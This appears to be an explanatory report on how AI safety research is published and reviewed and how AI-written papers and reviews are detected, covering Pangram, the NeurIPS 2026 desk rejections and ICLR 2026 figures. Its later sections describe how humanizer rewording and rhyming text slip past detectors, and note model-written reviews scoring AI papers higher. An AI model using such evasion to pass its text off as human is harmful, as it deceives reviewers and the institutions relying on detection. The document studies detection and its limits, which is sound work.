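# What model-written papers and reviews mean for the reliability of AI safety research

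## How AI safety research is published, and what readers rely on

Researchers now use language models (AI systems that produce text, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini) to write papers, reviewers use them to write peer reviews, and both use them to compile literature surveys. AI safety research is especially exposed because much of it reaches readers as company reports, forum posts and preprints (papers made public before peer review, or without it). A model may have written a safety paper, the reviews that got it into a conference, and the survey that cites it. What readers can still trust depends largely on what they trusted before, which was often less reliable than it seemed.

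EA Forum's *AI safety* page defines AI safety as the study of ways to reduce the risks that artificial intelligence poses. Alignment research is the part of it concerned with what AI systems aim at and whether people can correct them. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Some of the work is mathematics or philosophy. Much of the rest is experimental. Researchers probe a network's internals, or set up situations in which a model could deceive its users and record what it does. The value of an experimental paper depends on whether the experiments ran as described and support the conclusion, and a reader can't determine that from the text alone.

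### Where the research appears

AI safety papers usually appear first on arXiv, a free preprint server. Its volunteer moderators check whether a submission is on topic and has the form of scholarly work, but they do not peer-review it. Researchers use arXiv mainly because it is fast. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about the field's distance from academia, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI.

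Many of the same papers later go to the big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which carry more prestige in this field than most journals. Workshops, small meetings that often run alongside a conference, take shorter or less finished work. *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the founders of a new journal for alignment research, says that workshops sometimes support high-quality research but have poor quality filters.

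AI companies publish technical reports and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, its risks and the tests the developer ran. No outside referee has to approve them. The companies do review what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers there, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned optics rather than rigour. A former researcher at the company also said that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is anonymous testimony about one company. If it holds more widely, published results that are alarming have met more internal resistance than reassuring ones, though review by legal staff is a poor substitute for review by a referee.

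AI safety research is also published on forums. LessWrong is a discussion site of the rationalist community, the Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot, and the EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement. Nobody referees posts on these forums before they appear. The Alignment Forum does vet authors, so its readers know something about who wrote a post. According to Transformer, an author must first gain the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

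People have long disagreed about whether forum comments can serve as peer review. Commenters on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post about academic publishing, argued that they work better than journal review because forum readers discuss a paper in public and within days, whereas journal referees discuss it in private. One commenter who had moved from neuroscience called the wait for journal review an "insane slowdown". *An alignment journal features and policies*, written by the journal's founders, agrees that forums are faster but objects that only the most popular work gets deep expert review there. Both sides can be right, since a famous post may get harder scrutiny than any conference would give it while a less popular post gets none. Forum readers can at least see how much scrutiny a post has had by looking at its comments.

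The Alignment Journal is an attempt to fill the gap with paid reviewers and a public "reviewer abstract" setting out each accepted paper's strengths and caveats. It began by inviting selected papers, with open submissions planned for October 2026. Even if it thrives, a large part of the literature will stay outside it, because it commonly rejects without review several kinds of paper that make up a lot of safety research. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* says these include benchmark papers, model evaluations that bring no theoretical advance, and interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model.

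### How much of the field is unreviewed

Judging by conference papers, more AI safety research is peer-reviewed than the field's reputation suggests. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at ten major venues in 2020, or 0.5% of all the papers those venues accepted. In 2025 it counted 1,282, or 6.4%, which is more than one reader could keep up with.

People who survey the field do not think peer-reviewed work covers all of it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) included only peer-reviewed work and acknowledged that this left out arXiv, often the first outlet for safety research, and the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual overview, processed every arXiv paper on alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year's worth of Twitter, and reduced them to about 800 links. Its compilers say that they are not specialists in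 most of this material and spent only about two hours on each entry. A newcomer who starts from the EA Forum page also finds arXiv preprints listed next to posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum itself.

None of this measures reliance directly. A better measure would be the share of works cited in safety papers that had passed review when they were cited, but that figure seems to be missing. The closest evidence is a small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), in which one person coded ten alignment papers for good scientific practice and found independent verification in none. The usual 95% interval for zero out of ten includes true rates as high as 27.8%, and from this the paper concludes that the practice cannot be common. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for coding mistakes or an unrepresentative sample, so the result is only weak evidence.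 It is still worrying, because outside verification is the one check that doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text.

### How a conference reviews a paper

Conferences handle their submissions in one batch. ICLR's timetable for its 2027 meeting allows twelve weeks from submission on 16 September 2026 to decisions on 9 December, with reviews released on 29 October.

Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. This anonymity is weak, since both ICLR and NeurIPS let authors post the same paper on arXiv under their own names. The organisers first desk-reject papers that break the rules on length, anonymity or ethics, which means these papers do not get a full review. Sometimes they discover a violation and desk-reject a paper after reviewing has begun. The other papers each go to several reviewers, under an area chair who oversees a group of papers.

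In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks each reviewer to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The area chair then writes a first meta-review that tells the authors which objections matter most. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the reply and may change their scores, and the area chair recommends a decision, which more senior chairs confirm or question. The scores do not bind the area chair, who may overrule even unanimous reviewers with a thorough enough justification.

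ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions in its retrospective on that year's reviewing. The organisers desk-rejected 779 of these, and authors withdrew 5,042. About 18,000 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which was 27.4% of all submissions and 39% of those neither desk-rejected nor withdrawn.

Acceptance is weaker evidence than outsiders tend to assume. Neither conference requires reviewers to read the appendix, where authors usually put their proofs and experimental details. NeurIPS also treats code as supplementary material, so a reviewer can approve a paper without opening it. A reviewer who rates their confidence 3 out of 5, "fairly confident", is declaring that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Acceptance means that a few informed people read some nine pages and found the paper sound and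 interesting. This is some evidence that the paper is good, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has repeated the experiment.

### The signs readers went by

With checking this thin, readers fell back on indirect signs of quality. Most of these worked because they were expensive to fake.

The most obvious signal readers relied on was the labour that went into a paper. The alignment journal's founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, including salaries, and few people spend that much on a claim they don't believe. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) notes that the AI Scientist, an early system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper, did so for under $15. Its papers are hardly equal to typical human ones, and a substantial fraction of its experiments failed because of coding errors. But the two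 can look alike on the page, so a finished paper no longer shows that anyone thought the question was worth half a year of work.

Of the signs of quality that readers rely on, polished prose has the best evidence against it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a detection program on the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, from three servers and dated January 2018 to June 2024, to estimate which authors had help from a model. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of model use, but with a worse chance in AI-assisted papers, where a person had used a model for part of the work. The same reversal appeared in referees'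 scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, the part of the study closest to AI safety.

The finding has limits. The program misses people who heavily rewrite a model's text, the study design cannot establish cause, and the models are now several generations old. Complexity is also a narrow measure of good writing. Still, readers have a problem, because whether elaborate prose counts for or against a paper depends on whether a model helped write it, which they don't know.

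Readers could once take references as a sign that an author had read the field. A model can now produce a convincing bibliography in seconds, sometimes including works that do not exist. These fabricated references are among the easier failures to catch. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR ran software that looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web, had at least three people examine each flagged paper, and desk-rejected the confirmed cases. This check confirms that the cited works exist, but not that the author opened them or that they support the sentences that cite them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models went on to cite newer works and more books, so a wide bibliography may reflect a better search, even if the author did not read more.

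An author's reputation is harder to manufacture than the other signs readers rely on. No model can give an unknown author ten years of sound results, and readers can ask a named author to defend a claim. Readers may therefore rely more on names as the other signs become less useful, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers could come to lean on pedigree and affiliation. That would be bad for alignment research, which has long drawn on independent researchers with neither. A name also doesn't prove that the work was done carefully, since a well-known researcher can sign a draft they have barely read as easily as anyone else.

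Accepting a paper takes considerable effort as long as people do the reviewing. When a reviewer hands the job to a model, acceptance looks the same to readers but is weaker evidence of the paper's quality. ICLR was concerned enough about this to run two detection programs on all its 2026 reviews and tell area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-generated.

### Copy-editing, drafting and doing the research

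"Written with AI" can mean very different things, and it helps to keep three degrees of involvement apart.

In copy-editing, a person writes the text and a model corrects the language, so the claims and evidence remain the person's own. Readers can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of quality, but they have little else to worry about except whether a correction changed the meaning, for instance by dropping a "may".

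In drafting, a person supplies the ideas and results and a model writes most of the sentences, so the text is model-written. Readers need to know whether the author checked each sentence against the actual study, because a model can add a plausible reason, limitation or citation that nobody on the team had in mind.

When a model does the research, by proposing hypotheses, writing code, running experiments or interpreting results, the doubt is about the findings rather than the wording. The experiment may not have measured what the paper claims, and there may be no one who understands it well enough to notice. Feng and Liu distinguish two cases. In "vibe researching", agents do most of the execution while a person directs them, checks the output and answers for it. For fully automated research, they list quality control as "AI (or none)" and accountability as "Unclear". Their classification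 does not show how often the person who is supposed to check the output does so.

Conference organisers mainly distinguish between using a model for writing and using it for research. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires disclosure when a model helped to form hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods, prove theorems or interpret results. It only recommends disclosure when a model drafted parts of the paper or edited it for readability. The categories overlap in places, since disclosure is mandatory for help to "implement methods" but voluntary for help to "create or edit software code", and in machine learning these are often the same work.

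A model's share of the research can also differ from its share of the writing. A researcher could have agents run every experiment and then write the paper by hand, and the prose would show no sign of them. A careful experimenter with weak English could do all the research alone and have a model draft the text, and the paper would look machine-made throughout.

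## How AI-written text is detected, and what a detector score shows

A detection program can use only the wording of a text. Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is AI-written without deciding who wrote any single paper. A conference that wants to reject papers for being AI-written has to classify each one, which is harder to do fairly.

### Estimating the AI share of a collection

Weixin Liang and colleagues developed the usual method for detecting AI-written text in whole collections of documents. It relies on language models using some words much more often than people do, and others less often. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied it to papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML.

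The analyst starts with two reference collections, one that people wrote and one that language models wrote, and counts how often each word occurs in each. These counts give two probabilities for any new piece of text x. P_H(x) is the probability of seeing its words if a person wrote it, and P_L(x) is the probability if a language model did. Word order plays no role. The method then treats the collection under study as a mixture of the two:

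P(x) = (1 − α) × P_H(x) + α × P_L(x)

Here α is the share of model-written text. The analyst picks the value of α that makes the observed texts x₁, x₂, … most probable, which means maximising

log L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P_H(xᵢ) + α × P_L(xᵢ)]

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the share of model-written sentences, α, that best fits the word frequencies in a batch of new papers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a word occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 20 of every 1,000 model sentences, and 5 of every 1,000 sentences in the batch. The best-fitting α is then (5 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 21%. The real method uses the whole vocabulary, so one author's fondness for a word has little effect on the estimate.

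Individual quirks tend to cancel out over thousands of texts, but shifts that affect everyone bias α, the estimated share of model-written text. If people start using words that are common in model output, α rises even though models are writing no more than before. If newer models use those words less, α falls. Sharma and colleagues took their reference text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and acknowledge that this may undercount text from Claude and Gemini. They consider the limitation minor because GPT-4o dominated the market in the period they studied, but it would be a much bigger problem for papers written in 2026.

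Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how much detection can worsen when a new model arrives. They had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, then trained detectors only on a company's earlier models and tested them on its later ones. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 later versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detection also dropped sharply when a detector used only word frequencies. The study didn't test mixture estimation, but that method depends on the same word frequencies, so a fall in α could simply mean that authors have switched to a newer model.

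Sharma and colleagues also calculated α for single papers and reviews, and counted any text above 0.15 as AI-assisted. The method is less reliable for single texts, especially reviews, which may be only a few hundred words long, so a few unusual word choices can move the estimate.

### How Pangram classifies a single text

Pangram is a commercial detector, from a company of the same name, that NeurIPS has used to screen papers and LessWrong uses to screen posts. It is a language model that the company trained further to tell AI text from human text. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026), by three of the company's researchers, explains that the detector uses no hand-picked features and doesn't calculate perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Many older detectors relied on perplexity.

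Pangram trains its classifier on human texts, each paired with a text that a model wrote on the same topic, so the classifier cannot tell human from AI writing by topic. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) calls the model-written texts "synthetic mirrors". *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), a programmer's summary of the company's July 2026 paper, adds that models also edit parts of the human texts to give the classifier examples of mixed authorship.

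Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. The detector score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper with 8 of its 20 windows flagged scores 40%. A score of 100% means that every window passed the threshold, which a window can do even when a person wrote part of it.

A detector can score the same passage differently depending on how much of the surrounding text it is given. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer reports that a section of about 300 words from an old essay scored 100% AI, while the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, scored 100% human. When he cut the section into smaller pieces, those were also scored as human. He denies using AI at all. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) also found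 sentences that changed category when only the text around them had changed. A score for a short extract therefore deserves less trust than a score for a whole document, especially when an accuser has gone looking for the most suspicious paragraph.

### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

NeurIPS used Pangram's scores to reject papers from its 2026 position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. The track had a stricter rule on AI writing than the main conference. People had to write the paper and could use AI in the text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", though they could use it in the research behind the paper. Authors had to declare how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

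In a blog post, the chairs argued that a responsible author might check every line a model produced, but reviewers cannot know this, so submitting AI-generated text shifts the work of checking to them (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on the submissions, and 273 of 969 (28.2%) scored 100%. They found this surprisingly high and compared it with other venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. FAccT's 2022 papers served as a control because they predate ChatGPT.

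| Venue | Papers | Score of 100% | Score of 90% or more | Score of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 (control) | 159 | none | none | none |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | none | 1.0% | 1.0% |

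Pangram flagged none of the 159 papers in the control, which is good evidence that it does not mistake this style of academic argument for AI writing. Its false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags) could still be as high as a little over 2%, but that would account for only about 23 of the 969 submissions, far fewer than 273. Hardly anyone writing for FAccT in 2022 could have asked a chatbot to polish a draft, so the control does not test whether Pangram flags the kind of AI use that the rule allowed.

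The chairs worried that large windows could cause a paper to be flagged for a little permitted editing, so they tested smaller ones on ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With windows of about 100 words, the average fell to 91%, and seven of the ten scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, the average was 61.8% and none reached 90%. The chairs chose 100-word windows, which reduced the share of real submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. This drop doesn't measure how many submissions had been wrongly flagged, because the smaller windows also lowered the scores of papers known to be entirely AI-generated.

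They also tested twelve kinds of AI use. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it in different ways:

- Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly permissible.
- Heavy line editing, restructuring, translation and revision by a person and a model in turns were borderline.
- Writing from a one-sentence plan, changing the argument, writing an original passage, and writing a passage for a person to touch up were clearly impermissible.
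- Two diagnostic tests inserted obvious chatbot phrases, or had the model complete a growing share of the passage.

Pangram flagged none of the permissible cases and flagged the impermissible ones. It never flagged a passage when the model had completed 20% or less of it. These results are encouraging, but ten samples are very few. If Pangram flags none of ten proofread passages, the true rate at which it flags such passages could still be as high as 28%.

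The chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, normally without appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with several solo submissions or another desk rejection. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or made no declaration. Presumably the chairs thought a high score combined with a denial suggested dishonesty. This last rule is the weakest part of the scheme, because an author who truthfully denied using AI but was falsely flagged would face a lower threshold than one who admitted to some use.

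A further 123 submissions, with scores from 80% to just under 90%, faced rejection unless their authors sent a version history by 15 June 2026 marking the draft before AI was used, the draft after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. The authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that a person had checked the text afterwards.

Critics objected that nobody had validated the detector on the kind of papers it was judging. A post on Reddit's machine learning forum called it "uncalibrated". The poster ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and reported scores between 24% and 69%, adding that such scores do not necessarily indicate AI authorship. The scores are awkward for the chairs but hard to interpret, because they are false positives if the chairs wrote the papers without AI but may be correct if a model helped. None reaches 80%, so the chairs'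 rule would not have penalized these papers unless the authors had failed to declare AI use.

The broader objection is sound. The right test would use recent position papers whose writing history is known, including papers by people who had a model correct their English. The appeals should have produced such a collection, but NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many authors appealed or how many succeeded. ICML was more cautious when it enforced a ban on AI use among some of its 2026 reviewers. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference used no generic text detector, and a person verified every flagged case.

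### How often a flag is right

An organiser cannot work out how many flags are wrong from even a well-validated false positive rate alone, because that number also depends on how many of the papers are model-written.

Take 1,000 papers and a detector with 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of model-written papers, and a false positive rate of 1%. If 10% of the papers are model-written, the detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human ones. So 90 of its 99 flags, about 91%, are correct. If only 1% are model-written, it catches 9 of 10 and wrongly flags about 10 of 990, and only about 48% of its flags are correct. The detector is equally good in both cases. With recall r, false positive rate f and a model-written share p, the proportion of correct flags is

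r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is the chance that it flags a human-written text. People easily mistake this for the chance that a flagged text is human-written. VeryFinePrint (2026), who runs a community for romance readers, makes this mistake in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, an otherwise careful test.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers are model-written and a detector catches 9 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, which Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram on human abstracts, about 98% of flags would be correct. However, that rate applies to text no model has touched. If 400 of the other papers had permitted copy-editing by a model, and the detector flagged 5% of those, it would add 20 wrong flags, and fewer than a third of all flags would be correct. The 5% is an assumption, but the NeurIPS tests were too small to rule it out.

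### Independent tests of Pangram

Pangram rarely flags untouched human writing as AI-generated. Nakajima and Mizuno ran version 3.3.2, the one NeurIPS used, on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran version 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found that version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts, although one of the co-authors works for Pangram. These results fit earlier ones. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas as finding high accuracy, and *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Pangram as the only detector that can hold false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

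The test closest to informal AI safety writing is *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026), by a member of the LessWrong team. Ruby hoped to collect a prize for finding a false positive, and so chose old passages that seemed likely to trigger one. Pangram flagged none of 1,226 passages from before 2020, by 658 writers.

Old public text may have been in Pangram's training data with the label "human", which is a fair worry about nearly all these tests. The best answer to it may be *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which also found very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT. Applicants send these essays to universities and mostly do not publish them, so they are less likely to have been in the training data. The rate was much higher when the study counted Pangram's "mixed" label as AI. Studies differ on this choice, so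 their headline figures are often not comparable.

Pangram can miss a much larger share of AI-written abstracts when a model rewrites existing ones than when it writes new ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested version 3.2 on 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote a new abstract from the body of the article, Pangram missed under 3%. When Gemini rewrote the existing abstract without seeing the article, Pangram missed 36% of those from 2013–15 and 20% of those from 2023–25. Nakajima and Mizuno ran version 3.3.2 on their own set of model-rewritten abstracts, and it missed most of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer.

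Karr and colleagues present the same numbers as a problem of fairness, because Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of legitimate abstracts in which a model had only improved the author's wording. Pangram flagged no light editing in the NeurIPS tests, but there the model was asked only to correct spelling, grammar and awkward phrases. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human-like, which probably replaced much of the wording. Desai and colleagues explain that Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only once a model has changed enough of a text, which it judges by how far the sequences of words still match. So a flag is unlikely after proofreading and quite likely after a request to "improve this paragraph", though many authors would call both editing.

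Karr and colleagues also ran Pangram on the unedited published abstracts. It flagged none of those from 2013–15 but 14.9% of those from 2023–25, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. They rightly decline to call these false positives, since some authors surely used AI. They also found that texts with more long and academic words tended to score higher. Style may therefore explain part of the gap between fields, but it can't easily explain all of it, because Pangram flagged no older abstracts in any of the four fields.

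The worry that detectors wrongly flag non-native writers goes back to 2023, when researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), which revisits the question for Czech, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays on average, against 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had low perplexity, probably because people use plainer, more predictable words in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's thesis, reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays after ChatGPT was asked to enrich their vocabulary.

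Results for one of those detectors don't generalize to Pangram, or even to the others, so a claim that "AI detectors" are or are not biased means little unless it names the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%.

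Pangram was not among the 13, and there is less direct evidence on it. Emi and Spero claimed in 2024 that it had no bias against non-native writers, but the company later announced that version 3.3 had reduced false positives on their writing, so earlier versions must have produced some. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports another blogger's test, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles published in the Pan African Review before 2024. That is reassuring about text written without a model. Papers that researchers write in a second language and then have a model correct are a harder case, and nobody seems to have tested Pangram on a large set of them.

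AI-written text is much harder to detect when authors try to hide it. Karr and colleagues passed the AI rewrites through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to get past detectors, and Pangram 3.2 then missed more than 96% of them. The company reports that later versions do better but concedes that humanized text remains harder to detect. In June 2026 a journalist at Indicator found that Pangram struggled with AI text that rhymed or repeated itself, and got 86% of 588 such samples past it. The journalist was still fairly impressed, which seems right because research papers rarely rhyme. But a low score is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, and screening will mostly catch authors who did not try to hide their use of AI.

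Specialised detectors may soon be unnecessary. Desai and colleagues gave general-purpose models a single text and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as the specialised detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written texts. Another general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. These models also give reasons and quote passages, which an accused author can at least dispute, although a plausible explanation doesn't make a verdict correct.

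### What no score shows

A high detector score is evidence about who wrote the sentences, not who had the ideas. *IdeaLens* (2026) demonstrates this with 50 short stories that people wrote from scratch, following outlines by GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary detectors classify such stories as human because they judge the prose. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, IdeaLens, a detector built to find AI ideas, classified 68% of these stories correctly, while Claude Fable 5.2 classified 98% correctly. The same methods would probably not work as well on research papers. The idea of each story is its plot, which is all on the page, but the important idea in a paper may have come from a conversation months earlier, and the field's conventions fix much of the paper's structure.

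A detector score also doesn't show who ran the experiments. The NeurIPS rule restricted AI only in the final text, so agents were allowed to run all the experiments, and a paper produced that way can score 0%.

A detector score also doesn't show whether a paper's claims are true. A model can describe a sound result accurately, and people published false results long before language models existed. The version histories that NeurIPS asked for could show how a text was written, but a reader needs the code, logs and data to check whether an experiment ran as described.

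## How many papers and reviews are model-written

Detector scores for a whole venue can show how common AI-written text has become there. For AI safety, the best data come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a meeting for researchers who study what goes on inside neural networks. It has run three times, at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. In 2026 its chairs ran the detector Pangram on every submission and review, using the same version and threshold as NeurIPS had used on its position papers. Pangram's chief executive gave them the credits for this.

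### Papers at the workshop

Submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801, and the last increase took only seven months. The chairs think much of this is the ordinary growth of a young field, and they did not try to work out how much AI tools had added.

Single-author papers also rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 (roughly 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (roughly 190), which accounts for more than a quarter of the workshop's growth. The share of papers whose first author had led more than one submission to the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Both groups had higher detector scores than the average submission. One person with a coding agent may now be able to produce what used to take a team. But an influx of students would produce much the same pattern, since newcomers often have no co-authors and may rely more on models. The journal TMLR has also reported a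 13-fold rise in single-author papers in one year, so the change isn't limited to interpretability.

Before reviewing began, the chairs ran two automatic screens. One flagged abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated, and the other looked for fabricated references. A chair then examined every flagged paper, and the chairs desk-rejected only the 59 (about 7% of submissions) with an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabrications. The 7% is not an estimate of how many submissions were model-written, because a model-written paper with a clear abstract and real references would have gone through to review.

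The chairs are experts in the subject, but they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims. They wanted to publish some of the high-scoring abstracts as examples, but nearly all the authors they asked refused, so outsiders can't judge for themselves how bad these abstracts were.

Detector scores were lowest among the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose to highlight. Over 90% of them had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Scores rose with each lower tier and were highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers. The desk-rejected papers scored high partly because the workshop used Pangram to help select them. With the other papers, reviewers may have been responding to weak research, to prose that sounded like a chatbot, or to both. Several had complained about having to review low-effort AI papers, so some prejudice against the style is quite possible.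 Either way, someone who reads only the spotlight papers will see far less model-written text than someone who reads everything the workshop received.

### Reviews at the workshop

Almost every review in 2024 read as human-written. By 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage as model-written in half of the reviews, and every passage in 17%. These scores are coarse because reviews are usually only a few passages long.

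The chairs also compared the ratings in AI and human reviews. To exclude ambiguous cases, they counted a paper as AI-generated only if Pangram flagged at least 75% of its body, and a review only if Pangram flagged all of its text. AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI reviewers and 3.08 from human ones. The AI reviewers might have been assigned better papers, so the chairs also compared the reviews of the 24 AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. On average, the AI reviews' scores for these papers were 1.38 points higher, and their ratings on all four components were also higher.

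The 1.38-point gap comes from only 24 papers. If the gap varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 2.0. The direction of the gap would then be fairly certain, but its size would not. The gap also nearly doubled when the comparison narrowed to these papers, which is another reason not to quote 1.38 as a general figure.

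Reviewers in the study also decided for themselves whether to use a model, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. People who paste a paper into a chatbot may know less about the subject, or care less, and might have given generous scores anyway. The study compared only reviews of AI-generated papers, so it can't show that models score AI writing higher than human writing, because they may give high scores to every paper. There is some evidence of this from ICLR 2026, where scores across all submissions rose with the amount of AI text in the review.

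### ICLR 2026

That evidence comes from Pangram (2025), which analysed the conference after a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), the company screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. For the reviews it used a newer model, EditLens, which sorts texts into five levels from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. EditLens rated 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

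Pangram sells AI detection, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but its control is convincing. When it ran EditLens on ICLR's reviews from 2022, the model classified none as fully AI-generated and wrongly labeled only about 1 in 1,000 "lightly edited". Unless reviewers' writing habits have changed a great deal in four years, people wrote few of those 15,899 reviews without AI.

If the AI reviews were distributed at random, a paper with four reviews had about a 61% chance of getting at least one and a 20% chance of getting two or more, so most authors at ICLR 2026 probably received one. Workload may partly explain the AI reviews. Slashdot reports that reviewers had an average of five papers each and two weeks to review them, a load that one of the programme chairs called much higher than in the past.

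There is no official count to compare with Pangram's. ICLR ran two detectors of its own, but its retrospective on the 2026 reviews doesn't give the number of reviews that both flagged. The number of punishments wouldn't help much, because ICLR had decided to act only where an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

Pangram found less AI text in the papers than in the reviews. It judged 61% of submissions to be mostly human-written and flagged more than half the text in 9%, including several hundred papers that were entirely AI-generated. The true share of AI-generated papers was slightly higher, because ICLR had already removed some that were fully AI-generated. NeurIPS reports that Pangram detected only 1% of accepted papers as AI-generated. The 9% and 1% figures may use different cut-offs, but they fit what happened at the workshop, where reviewers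 rejected most of the heavily AI-generated papers. Both are far below the 28.2% of NeurIPS position papers that scored 100%. Position papers need no experiments, so a model can write an entire one in one go.

### Other figures from 2026

No figure comparable to the 21% seems to exist yet for the reviews of ICLR 2027. The closest evidence comes from *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), which ran two freely available detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on reviews from several years. It set each detector's threshold to flag only 0.1% of 110,080 reviews from before 2023. Between ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2027, the share that GigaCheck flagged changed little, while the share that MELD flagged kept rising. AI reviews may still be spreading while GigaCheck misses text from the newest models, or they may have levelled off while MELD reacts to something else. GigaCheck also reads only the first 1,024 tokens of a text,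 roughly 750 words, so it would miss AI text that comes late in a long review.

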